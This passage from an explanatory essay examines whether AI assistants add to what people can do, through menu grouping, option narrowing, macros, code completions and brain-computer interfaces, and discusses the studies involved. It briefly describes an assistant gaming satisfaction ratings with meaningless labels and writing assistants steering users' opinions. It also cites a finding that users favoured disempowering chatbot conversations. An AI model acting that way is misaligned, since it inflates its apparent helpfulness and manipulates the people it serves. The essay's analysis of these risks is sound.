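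Heitzig and Potham also sketch a way for a robot to group a person's possible goals. The robot has a few buttons and can attach one plan to each. It starts with one randomly chosen goal per button and finds a good plan for it. It then assigns every goal to the button whose plan serves it best, finds a new plan for each group of goals, and repeats. The result is a small set of plans that covers a wide range of goals. But this method groups goals by what a single plan can achieve, so it might put "set the table for dinner" with "lay out a jigsaw" because both begin by clearing the table. The sketch assumes a perfectly rational person who always presses the best button. A real person would need groups with labels that made sense to them, even if those groups served their goals a little less well.

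### Do people do worse with more options?

Psychologists use the term choice overload for harm from having too many options, such as lower satisfaction or failure to choose anything. In the best-known study, Iyengar and Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in a grocery store. Of the shoppers who saw six jams, 30% bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

That result has not held up as a general rule. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 people. On average, the small sets had 7 options and the large ones 34. The mean effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.12, where positive numbers mean overload. An attempt to repeat the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket found no effect either.

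The results varied more between experiments than chance would explain. Experts and people who already knew what they liked did relatively better with more options, by about half a standard deviation. Published papers reported more overload than unpublished ones, which suggests journals preferred striking results. Scheibehenne and colleagues also describe experiments in which a larger set reduced satisfaction only when people felt rushed.

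In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analyzed 99 observations from 7,202 people and reached a different conclusion. Overload was more likely when options were complex, the decision was difficult, or people were unsure of their preferences or mainly wanted to save effort. After accounting for these four factors, they found that a larger set had a significant overall effect.

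The two findings are compatible if large sets help some people and harm others. The menu formula predicts this pattern. The table shows how many options it gives people with different values of β, using the average set sizes from Scheibehenne and colleagues and ζ = 2:

| β | 7 items | 34 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

When the menu grows, someone with a β of 2 loses nearly half their options, someone with a β of 4 more than doubles theirs, and someone in between keeps about the same number. Time pressure and difficult decisions plausibly lower β, while clear preferences make it easier to find the right item.

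This supports the formula only loosely, because the experiments mostly measured how satisfied people were or whether they chose at all, and a satisfied person may not have found the item that suited them best. Scheibehenne and colleagues also looked for a curve in which adding options first helps and then hurts, but even with a curve, the size of the large set explained only 2% of the variation between experiments. Pooling the experiments could hide peaks that differ between people and products, but these data don't support a universal best menu length.

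### Labels can please people without helping them

Grouping seems to make people happier with their choices, at least when they don't know the options well. Mogilner, Rudnick and Iyengar (2008), in *The Mere Categorization Effect*, surveyed 391 people leaving the magazine aisles of ten supermarkets. The stores stocked between 331 and 664 magazines under 18 to 26 headings. Shoppers perceived more variety where there were more headings, and those who perceived more variety were more satisfied. The actual number of magazines made little difference.

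The stores may have differed in other ways, so the researchers followed this up with an experiment. They asked 61 students to pick a magazine from a large display. Every student saw the same magazines in the same places, but the signs above them divided the display into either 3 or 18 categories. The researchers told some students to choose a magazine they read regularly and the others to choose one they didn't. These are the average ratings out of 10:

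| | 3 categories | 18 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, unfamiliar magazine | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| Satisfaction, familiar magazine | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Perceived variety, unfamiliar magazine | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Perceived variety, familiar magazine | 6.6 | 6.8 |

More categories helped only the students who were choosing something unfamiliar. In a second experiment, with coffee, Mogilner and colleagues found that having more categories made people perceive more variety and feel more in control of their choice, even when the labels were uninformative. So the magazine signs may have helped students without guiding them to magazines they would like.

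Labels that carry no information can't help anyone find a particular coffee. An assistant trained on satisfaction ratings could therefore learn to add meaningless headings, which would raise its ratings without increasing users' effective options. To test whether a grouping increases what people can do, a designer would have to ask users to find something specific and count how often they succeed.

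For people who know the options well, it may matter more whether the groups match how they would group the options themselves. Morales, Kahn and colleagues (2004), in *Perceptions of Assortment Variety*, asked students how much they cared about the brand, flavor, price and size of microwave popcorn. A month later, each student chose from a list of 25 popcorns, organized by either what they cared about most or what they cared about least. Students who ate popcorn at least once a month perceived more variety when the list matched their priorities (3.8 compared with 3.2 on a five-point scale). How the list was organized made no significant difference to students who ate popcorn less often.

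This is a small result, since only 27 of the students were regular popcorn eaters, and their satisfaction with what they chose didn't differ significantly. But it shows why one arrangement won't suit everyone. The students ranked just four attributes in 15 different orders, although more than 80% of them used one of five orders.

Morales and colleagues also tested filters that let people go straight to the products they were looking for. People who used them perceived less variety and were less satisfied with the selection, because they never saw the other products. Such a filter could still help someone find the right item faster, but that person would learn less about the other options and so be less likely to think of them next time.

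### When an AI system removes some of the options

An assistant can remove options from a menu as well as sort them. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. Players tried to keep as many tiles as possible from catching fire in a forest laid out as a grid of 100 tiles. At each step they chose one burning tile to put out, while the fire spread at random from the others.

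An AI agent trained on the game scored every burning tile on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The system then let the player choose only from tiles whose scores were within ε of the best. If four tiles scored 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0 and ε was 0.1, the player could choose either of the first two. The other tiles stayed visible but faded. A small random boost sometimes let in a tile that had just missed the cutoff. With ε = 1 the player could choose any burning tile, and with ε = 0 there was usually only one option.

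At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people who had the full set of choices and 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone. Both differences were statistically significant.

Most of the improvement came from the AI agent. The two percentages imply that the agent alone did about 28% better than unaided people, so letting people choose among its highest-rated tiles added less than 2 percentage points. The researchers also found the best setting by comparing dozens of them on the same data, which tends to overstate the best result. Still, the small gain is interesting because people who played much worse than the agent improved on its performance when they had only a few good tiles to choose from. They seem to have known something useful that they couldn't apply when choosing from the whole grid.

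Straitouri and colleagues point out that their method should never do worse on average than either the person or the AI agent alone, because its settings include full choice and no choice. This depends on finding the best setting, which their algorithm searches for by testing the middle of each range of ε, dropping the ranges that do badly, and halving the rest to test again. In a simulation based on the players' data, they allowed it 30,000 games. No single person would play that many, so a system like this would have to use a setting that suits the average player.

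The game also leaves out the hardest part of helping people in general, which is working out what each person wants. Every player had the same goal, and the AI agent had trained on it. If one player had wanted to save a particular corner of the forest, perhaps because there was a house in it, the system would have faded the tiles they needed, and they could not have overridden it. The researchers call the game a toy and say that higher-stakes uses would need safeguards for safety and fairness. Their study does show that people can benefit from a narrower choice when the system has been trained on their goal.

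### Grouping can change what people choose

The main objection to all this is that the menu itself influences what people choose. People tend to spread their choices evenly over the groups they see, so splitting a category in two can increase its total share. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

The limited-capacity model predicts that grouping will change what people choose if they start with no preference among the items shown. Suppose a lunch menu has four meat dishes, one fish dish and one vegetarian dish. Someone choosing at random from the flat list will pick the vegetarian dish 17% of the time. If they first choose at random between meat, fish and vegetarian, this rises to 33%.

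The same thing happens in a weaker form when people have a goal but little capacity. With β = 1 at each stage, their chances of getting the dish they want are as follows:

| Dish the person wants | Flat list | Grouped menu |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 35% | 58% |
| Vegetarian | 35% | 58% |
| One of the meat dishes | 35% | 27% |

Grouping makes two of the dishes easier to get and the other four harder. Heitzig and Potham's measure still rises from 0.74 to 0.96 options, so an assistant that maximized it would have a reason to use the lopsided grouping. At β = 5, people get what they want at least 96% of the time with either menu, so the grouping hardly matters. Grouping therefore most strongly steers the people with the least capacity, whom a grouped menu is meant to help.

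It is less certain how far real menus have this effect. *Categorization of Continuous Attributes* argues that categories affect people's preferences even when people know that the categories tell them very little. It studies categories set by a third party or a random process, in decisions where people trade off continuous attributes. For example, someone comparing hotels might care more about the gap between ratings of 4.4 and 4.5 if a website puts them in different bands. This is close to partition dependence, but the paper doesn't test whether people spread their choices over the groups in a menu.

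People with settled habits should be harder to steer. In the model, someone who eats fish once a week keeps that habit however many headings the menu has. This fits the magazine experiment, where the headings affected only people choosing something unfamiliar. So an assistant probably has the most influence when it introduces someone to a new program or a new kind of decision.

Groups of equal size would remove the effect for someone choosing at random, because each item would be as likely as it was on the flat list. But natural groups are rarely equal, and forcing them to be would produce confusing headings like "fish and two of the meat dishes". It is more practical to try several sensible groupings and see whether people's choices change. If they do, the assistant shouldn't treat those choices as good evidence of what people want. Users could also make or edit the groups themselves, which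 would help with unfamiliar headings too.

### Keeping the right option within reach

Narrowing a menu has a more serious risk than grouping it, because narrowing may remove the right option. Asking the person to confirm their choice won't help with this, because it only catches accidental selections.

As a safeguard, a statistical method called conformal prediction can guarantee how often the menu contains the right option. The assistant looks at past cases in which the right option is known and notes the score it gave that option each time. It then finds a cutoff that 95% of those scores reach, and in new cases it shows every option whose score reaches that cutoff. If new cases resemble the old ones, the right option will be on the menu about 95% of the time. The menu gets longer when the assistant is less confident. The wildfire system has no such guarantee, because the researchers chose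 ε to get the best average result.

A guarantee of 95% coverage across all requests allows poor coverage of unusual ones. If one request in 20 is unusual, the menu could include the right option for 99% of ordinary requests and only 19% of unusual ones and still reach 95% overall. Coverage will also look perfect if the assistant learns from past choices that people made on its own shortened menus, because every one of those choices was on the menu, however many people wanted something else.

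Another safeguard is a way back to the full set. Suppose that 19 of the 361 items are common and the assistant puts only those on its first screen. It could add a button that leads to the two-stage menu of all 361. If the person brings β = 3 to every screen, the results are as follows:

| Menu | Success with a common item | Success with any other item | Options by the power measure |
|---|---|---|---|
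| the 19 common items only | 53% | 0% | 5.3 |
| the 19 common items and a "show everything" button | 51% | 14% | 12 |
| 19 groups of 19 | 28% | 28% | 28 |

The button lowers the success rate for common items by just over one percentage point and more than doubles the person's options. The full two-stage menu scores higher still on the power measure, because the measure counts all 361 goals equally. But a person who wants a common item nine times out of ten would succeed 48% of the time with the short menu and its button, and 28% of the time with the full menu. Most people would probably prefer the short menu for everyday use, as long as the button is always available.

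These figures assume that people who need the button know they need it. Someone who doesn't know an option exists has no reason to look for it, and will probably settle for the closest thing on the short menu. The assistant could make this less likely by saying how many items it has left out and giving a few examples. It could also show the full menu once in every 20 requests and check how often people pick something the short menu would have omitted. Over 10,000 requests, that would give 500 checks. If the short menu leaves out what people want 5% of the time, about 25 of those checks should reveal it, provided people can find what they want on the full menu.

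## Do macros and automatic completions add to what a person can do?

A task often takes several steps, and a macro carries out all of them with one command. With text completion, the assistant proposes the next few words or lines, and the person accepts them with a single key. In both cases, the person could have reached the same result by doing every step themselves. A macro therefore adds nothing for the unlimited actor that empowerment assumes, provided the macro takes as many steps as it replaces.

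The answer changes with the horizon, which is how far ahead the measure looks. Suppose a device has four keys, every sequence of presses has a different result, and a macro presses 1-2-3-4:

| Horizon | Empowerment without the macro | Empowerment with the macro |
|---|---|---|
| four steps, including those inside the macro | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| the time four presses take, if the macro runs as fast as one press | 8 bits | 9.3 bits |
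| four decisions | 8 bits | 9.3 bits |

In the last two rows, each of the four turns can be one of the four keys or the macro, which gives 5⁴ = 625 sequences instead of 256. Researchers who train artificial agents face the same question. When an agent chooses among routines and runs each one to its end, the time between decisions varies. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a semi-Markov decision process.

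Even the last row understates how much a macro can help someone with limited capacity. Picking 1-2-3-4 out of all 256 four-key sequences takes 8 bits, while picking the macro out of five commands takes 2.3. Someone who has only 3 bits of capacity for the whole task can reliably get that result only if they have the macro or have already learned the sequence as a chunk.

### When does a macro pay for itself?

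The macro also makes everything else slightly harder to choose. With four equally likely keys, each press takes 2 bits and a four-key sequence takes 8. If the macro becomes a fifth key, as easy to choose as the others, every press takes log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. The sequence 1-2-3-4 drops to 2.3 bits, but every other four-key sequence rises to 9.3. If the person wants 1-2-3-4 a fraction *f* of the time, the average is

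2.3*f* + 9.3(1 − *f*),

which is below 8 bits only if *f* is more than about 18.5%. Extra macros raise this threshold quickly:

| Macros added | Cost of using a macro | Cost of any other four-key sequence | Share of use the macros need to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | 9.3 bits | 18.5% |
| 4 | 3 bits | 12 bits | 44% |
| 12 | 4 bits | 16 bits | 67% |

These thresholds are high because the macros are as prominent as the keys. If a person's habits match how often they need the macro, they will think of a rare one less readily. A single macro is then worth adding once it accounts for about 4% of use. At that point, choosing it takes 6.6 bits, and the bits needed to choose each of the other sequences rise only to about 8.1. So a designer can offer a fairly rare macro, but should make it less prominent than the keys.

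*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) studies the same trade-off for programs that learn by trial and error. Li and colleagues measure the difficulty of exploration by how unlikely random actions are to reach the goal. If we ignore the chance of stopping early, this gives almost the same threshold in the four-key example. They measure the difficulty of learning from experience by multiplying the number of available actions by the average number needed. That comes to 16 without the macro and 5(4 − 3*f*) with it, so by this measure the macro helps only when *f* is above 27%.

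They also proved that in some settings any macro makes learning harder. This happens when the solutions are spread so evenly over the possible sequences that no sequence is common enough to justify a macro. They tested their two measures on four puzzles and grid worlds, with 31 sets of macros for each. Together the measures predicted fairly well how much practice the programs needed, with most correlations around 0.7 or higher.

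A macro can also be too long. In *Exploration–Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017), an agent crosses a grid using routines that each move it up to a set number of squares. The best limit grows roughly with the square root of the grid's size, and agents with very long routines learned more slowly than agents with no routines.

Completions avoid part of this burden because one "accept" key can stand for whatever the assistant proposes. On a keyboard with 100 keys, an accept key for 40-character suggestions would save bits even if the suggestions were right only 0.2% of the time. But this calculation leaves out the effort of reading the suggestions, which is probably the main burden.

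### Completing only what is predictable

The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* learns when to stop. Its training starts from finished programs. The researchers cut each program at a random point, and a language model estimates how likely the text after the cut is. They then train the assistant on the longest continuation of *i* tokens (words or parts of words) for which

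−log₂ P(next *i* tokens | text so far) < η.

The threshold η is the total uncertainty, in bits, that a completion may contain. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 98% and 50%. The first three have a combined probability of 84%, and all four have a combined probability of 42%. An η of 0.32 allows a completion as long as its combined probability stays above 80%, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

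The connection with empowerment comes from a standard inequality:

I(next token; future text) ≤ H(next token).

The left side is the effective empowerment of the programmer's next token, given the text so far, and the right side is how unpredictable that token is. Predictable text must therefore have low empowerment, which is why the researchers leave it to the assistant.

However, the inequality holds in only one direction, and unpredictable text doesn't always matter. A programmer's choice between "total" and "result" as a variable name is hard to predict but makes no difference to what the program does.

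For someone whose habits match the language model's, text that passes the 80% threshold takes less than about 0.32 bits to choose, so completing it seems to save them typing but hardly any deciding. A beginner may have very different habits, so the same text could take them many bits. Completions are more likely to help a beginner produce results they couldn't before, although a beginner is also less able to check the completions.

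### Did it help anyone write better programs?

The researchers first tested the method with language models playing the programmer. The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own, for up to 50 rounds. The table shows how many of 554 programming problems it solved with the trained assistant, and with the best of the other assistants in the same comparison:

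| Simulated programmer | Model used as assistant | Trained with the η rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The trained assistant did best every time, though once by only 2 percentage points. The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* gives an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary continuations, but that figure matches only one of the six pairings. The average improvement across all six is about 107% over the assistant trained on the next 20 tokens. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure.

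A bigger problem is that the results include no simulated programmer working alone. The programmers were larger models than their assistants and couldn't change text already in the program, so the trained assistant may have done better mainly by inserting fewer mistakes. Acceptance rates are a poor guide to how much an assistant helped. With an untrained Llama assistant, the Llama programmer accepted 54% of the short suggestions and solved 16% of the problems. With the trained one, it accepted 32% and solved 28%.

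The researchers then tested 18 people, each on one of two Python problems. Participants worked for 25 minutes without an assistant and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant had been trained, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
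|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 people said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. It showed them roughly 9,000 characters of text, compared with 27,000 for the other assistant, which may be why they preferred it. But they accepted slightly fewer of its suggestions, about 17 compared with 21. They also deleted fewer characters with the trained assistant, but that may also just reflect its shorter suggestions, since the deletions were a larger share of the average suggestion (22% compared with 16%).

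The trained assistant in this study also used an η of 4, because people in a pilot study liked it. That allows completions with a combined probability as low as 6%, so they could include real decisions. (The language model that set the probabilities didn't know what problem the program was meant to solve, so some of this text may have been obvious to a person who did.)

The researchers don't report how many people solved their problem, so the study is evidence that people found this assistant less of a nuisance, but not that it let them do more. People's preferences can't show whether it did. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on conversations with the chatbot Claude and found that users gave more positive ratings than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

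### Controlling a robot with very few bits

Macros should matter most to people who can send only a few reliable commands, such as someone who controls a robot with brain signals. Suppose the system reads each command correctly 61% of the time. If the person can't correct mistakes, a task that needs four commands will succeed 14% of the time, while a macro that does the same task with one command will succeed 61% of the time. If the person can reject a misread command and try again, they will always succeed eventually, and the macro saves time by reducing the average number of attempts from 6.6 to 1.6. Whether a macro adds outcomes or only saves effort therefore depends on whether the person can recover from errors and how long they have.

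The 61% comes from *NOIR 2.0* (2025), in which Kim, Wang and colleagues built a robot arm with a library of skills, such as picking up an object. The user wears a cap that records electrical activity from the scalp. They choose one of four objects by looking at it while it flickers, then choose a skill by imagining moving their left hand, right hand or legs, or by resting. They clench their jaw to confirm or reject the choice the system has detected.

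The system identified the object correctly 88% of the time. If all four choices are equally likely and errors are spread evenly, the object choice carries 1.3 bits and the skill choice 0.4, for a total of 1.7 bits from 13 seconds of recording. At that rate, reliably choosing one of six directions to move the arm would take about 20 seconds, so steering it through a whole task that way would be too slow to be practical. With skills, one healthy participant finished three tabletop tasks in an average of 8.3 minutes, compared with 14.7 minutes for an earlier version of the system.

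Kim and colleagues also had the robot predict the next object and skill after seeing the task once, and it was right 83% of the time. If the user only has to accept or reject a prediction, their answer carries about 0.7 bits, but it can select one of 16 combinations. The predictions shortened two of the tasks and lengthened the third, pouring tea, from 8.9 to 12.6 minutes. Both versions of the system had a skill library, so these times don't show how much the skills contributed.

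Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, come closer to testing that. Fifteen pairs of healthy adults used two robots in a simulated kitchen to serve themselves food and drink within ten minutes. They used eye movements and brain signals to give commands of three sizes:

| What the person commands | Success | Average time when successful | Time spent giving commands |
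|---|---|---|---|
| each movement around the kitchen, then each action | 2 of 15 | 483 seconds | 250 seconds |
| a place to go, then each action | 12 of 15 | 425 seconds | 143 seconds |
| a food or drink to fetch | 10 of 15 | 151 seconds | 17 seconds |

Larger commands clearly helped people finish in time. Ten of the 15 pairs ran out of time when they had to steer, and none did when they could order a whole item. But 12 pairs succeeded with the medium-sized commands and only 10 with the largest, a difference that could be chance. All five failures with the largest commands must have been wrong deliveries. The person chose the item with brain signals alone, and in offline tests the system correctly told left from right only 59% of the time, or about 0.02 bits per reading. It did wait for three matching readings before acting. With the medium-sized commands, people first picked out the object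 by eye, so a misread signal mattered less.

The robots also retried failed grasps more readily when they had more autonomy, which accounts for some of the benefit. The largest commands covered only items and sequences that the designers had prepared, so they made a few outcomes much easier to get and left out the rest, such as putting a mug somewhere unusual.

The strongest evidence that assistance can add outcomes comes from a UCLA study in which an AI "copilot" inferred a user's goal from their brain signals and helped them reach it. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a task in which users moved four blocks with a robotic arm. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a paralyzed participant couldn't complete the arm task without the copilot and succeeded 93% of the time with it.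 In a separate cursor task, the copilot raised this participant's target hit rate 3.9-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for healthy participants. The change from failure to success on the arm task comes from one person, and the copilot isn't exactly a macro, because it adjusts its help as the person acts.

Assistance can reduce the number of decisions a person makes without saving time. In *Brain-Computer Interface meets ROS* (2017), a user steered a robot with brain signals while the robot avoided obstacles by itself. This took 19% fewer commands than steering with a keyboard without obstacle avoidance, but about 15% more time, because the system was slow to read each command.

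### Completions can steer the person

A suggestion makes one continuation easier to choose than the others, so it acts like a change to the person's prior policy. Suppose someone with a β of 3 is choosing between their own wording and the assistant's, and the suggestion raises the prior probability of the assistant's wording from 50% to 80%. If they prefer their own by 0.1 units of utility, their chance of using the assistant's rises from 43% to 75%. If they prefer their own by a full unit, it rises from 5% to 17%. Under this model, suggestions will mostly change choices people care little about, but they will also change some that people care about more.

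*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarizes several experiments in which writing assistants steered people on matters they might well care about. People wrote more positive reviews when the assistant leaned towards positive text. They were more likely to argue that social media is bad for society when the researchers had instructed the assistant to take that side. Paragraph-length suggestions seemed to influence opinions more than shorter ones.

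Stopping at decision points should reduce this kind of steering, because it keeps suggestions short and leaves the unpredictable parts to the writer. But the suggestions may still steer writers toward typical text, because they offer whatever is most likely. *When Stereotypes GTG* summarizes an experiment in which Indian writers using an assistant described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. A programmer usually wants typical text for a routine loop, but it could gradually replace what is distinctive in someone's letters or essays.

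### Completions can hide details

If 19 programmers in 20 would write "less than" at a given point in the code and the twentieth needs "less than or equal to", the η rule lets the assistant write "less than" for everybody. The twentieth programmer then has to notice a mistake instead of choosing the operator. The deletions in the coding study show that people caught some unwanted text, but not how much they missed.

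Easy undo is a partial answer. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, tested a robotic arm with two people who had tetraplegia and electrodes implanted in the brain. The user steered freely until the hand came near an object. The computer then took over more of the positioning as the hand got closer, following

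command = (1 − α) × computer's command + α × user's command.

The user's share of control, α, fell from 1 at the edge of the region around the object to 0.001 at the best position for grasping. Users regained full control as soon as they steered out of that region. Both people moved objects more successfully with this help than without it. In a test with two cubes close together, the one person who tried it lifted the correct cube in 92% of trials, so the help didn't stop him from choosing.

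Undo works only for mistakes that a person notices and can reverse. In the original *NOIR* (2023) system, users sometimes picked the wrong skill and left the objects in a state they couldn't recover from, so somebody had to reset the task by hand. An assistant should ask before taking a step that the user may be unable to reverse, however predictable the step is.

### Does the person lose the skill?

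Someone who always uses a macro stops practising the steps inside it. In the four-key example, they may have been able to run 1-2-3-4 as a chunk before they had the macro. If the chunk fades, the sequence will take 8 bits again whenever the macro isn't available.

We don't yet know how quickly this happens with completions. The coding study tested people without an assistant only at the start, so it can't show whether using one changed their own skill. The risk also depends on the person. The paralyzed participant in the UCLA study couldn't do the arm task unaided, so had no such skill to lose, but a student who accepts every suggested line may never learn to write those lines. An assistant could let students turn off completions for whatever they are trying to learn. Having it stop at decision points wouldn't help, because a beginner needs to practise the routine lines.

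Macros that people define themselves avoid some of these problems. People know the steps because they chose them, and can change a step that no longer fits. They are also unlikely to save a sequence they never use, although they may keep old macros for too long. Setting up a macro takes effort, but an assistant could suggest candidates. *A Compression-Inspired Framework for Macro Discovery* (2017) extracts macros for artificial agents from good solutions to related tasks, and *PICO* (2020) proposes keeping a robot's library of behaviours as free of duplicates as possible. An assistant could similarly extract macros from a person's past work, avoid duplicates, show the steps in each one, and let the person edit or reject it.

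Short macros with visible steps also let people find new uses for them. The users of *NOIR* had a limited set of skills, but some worked out that they could use the pushing skill to cut things.
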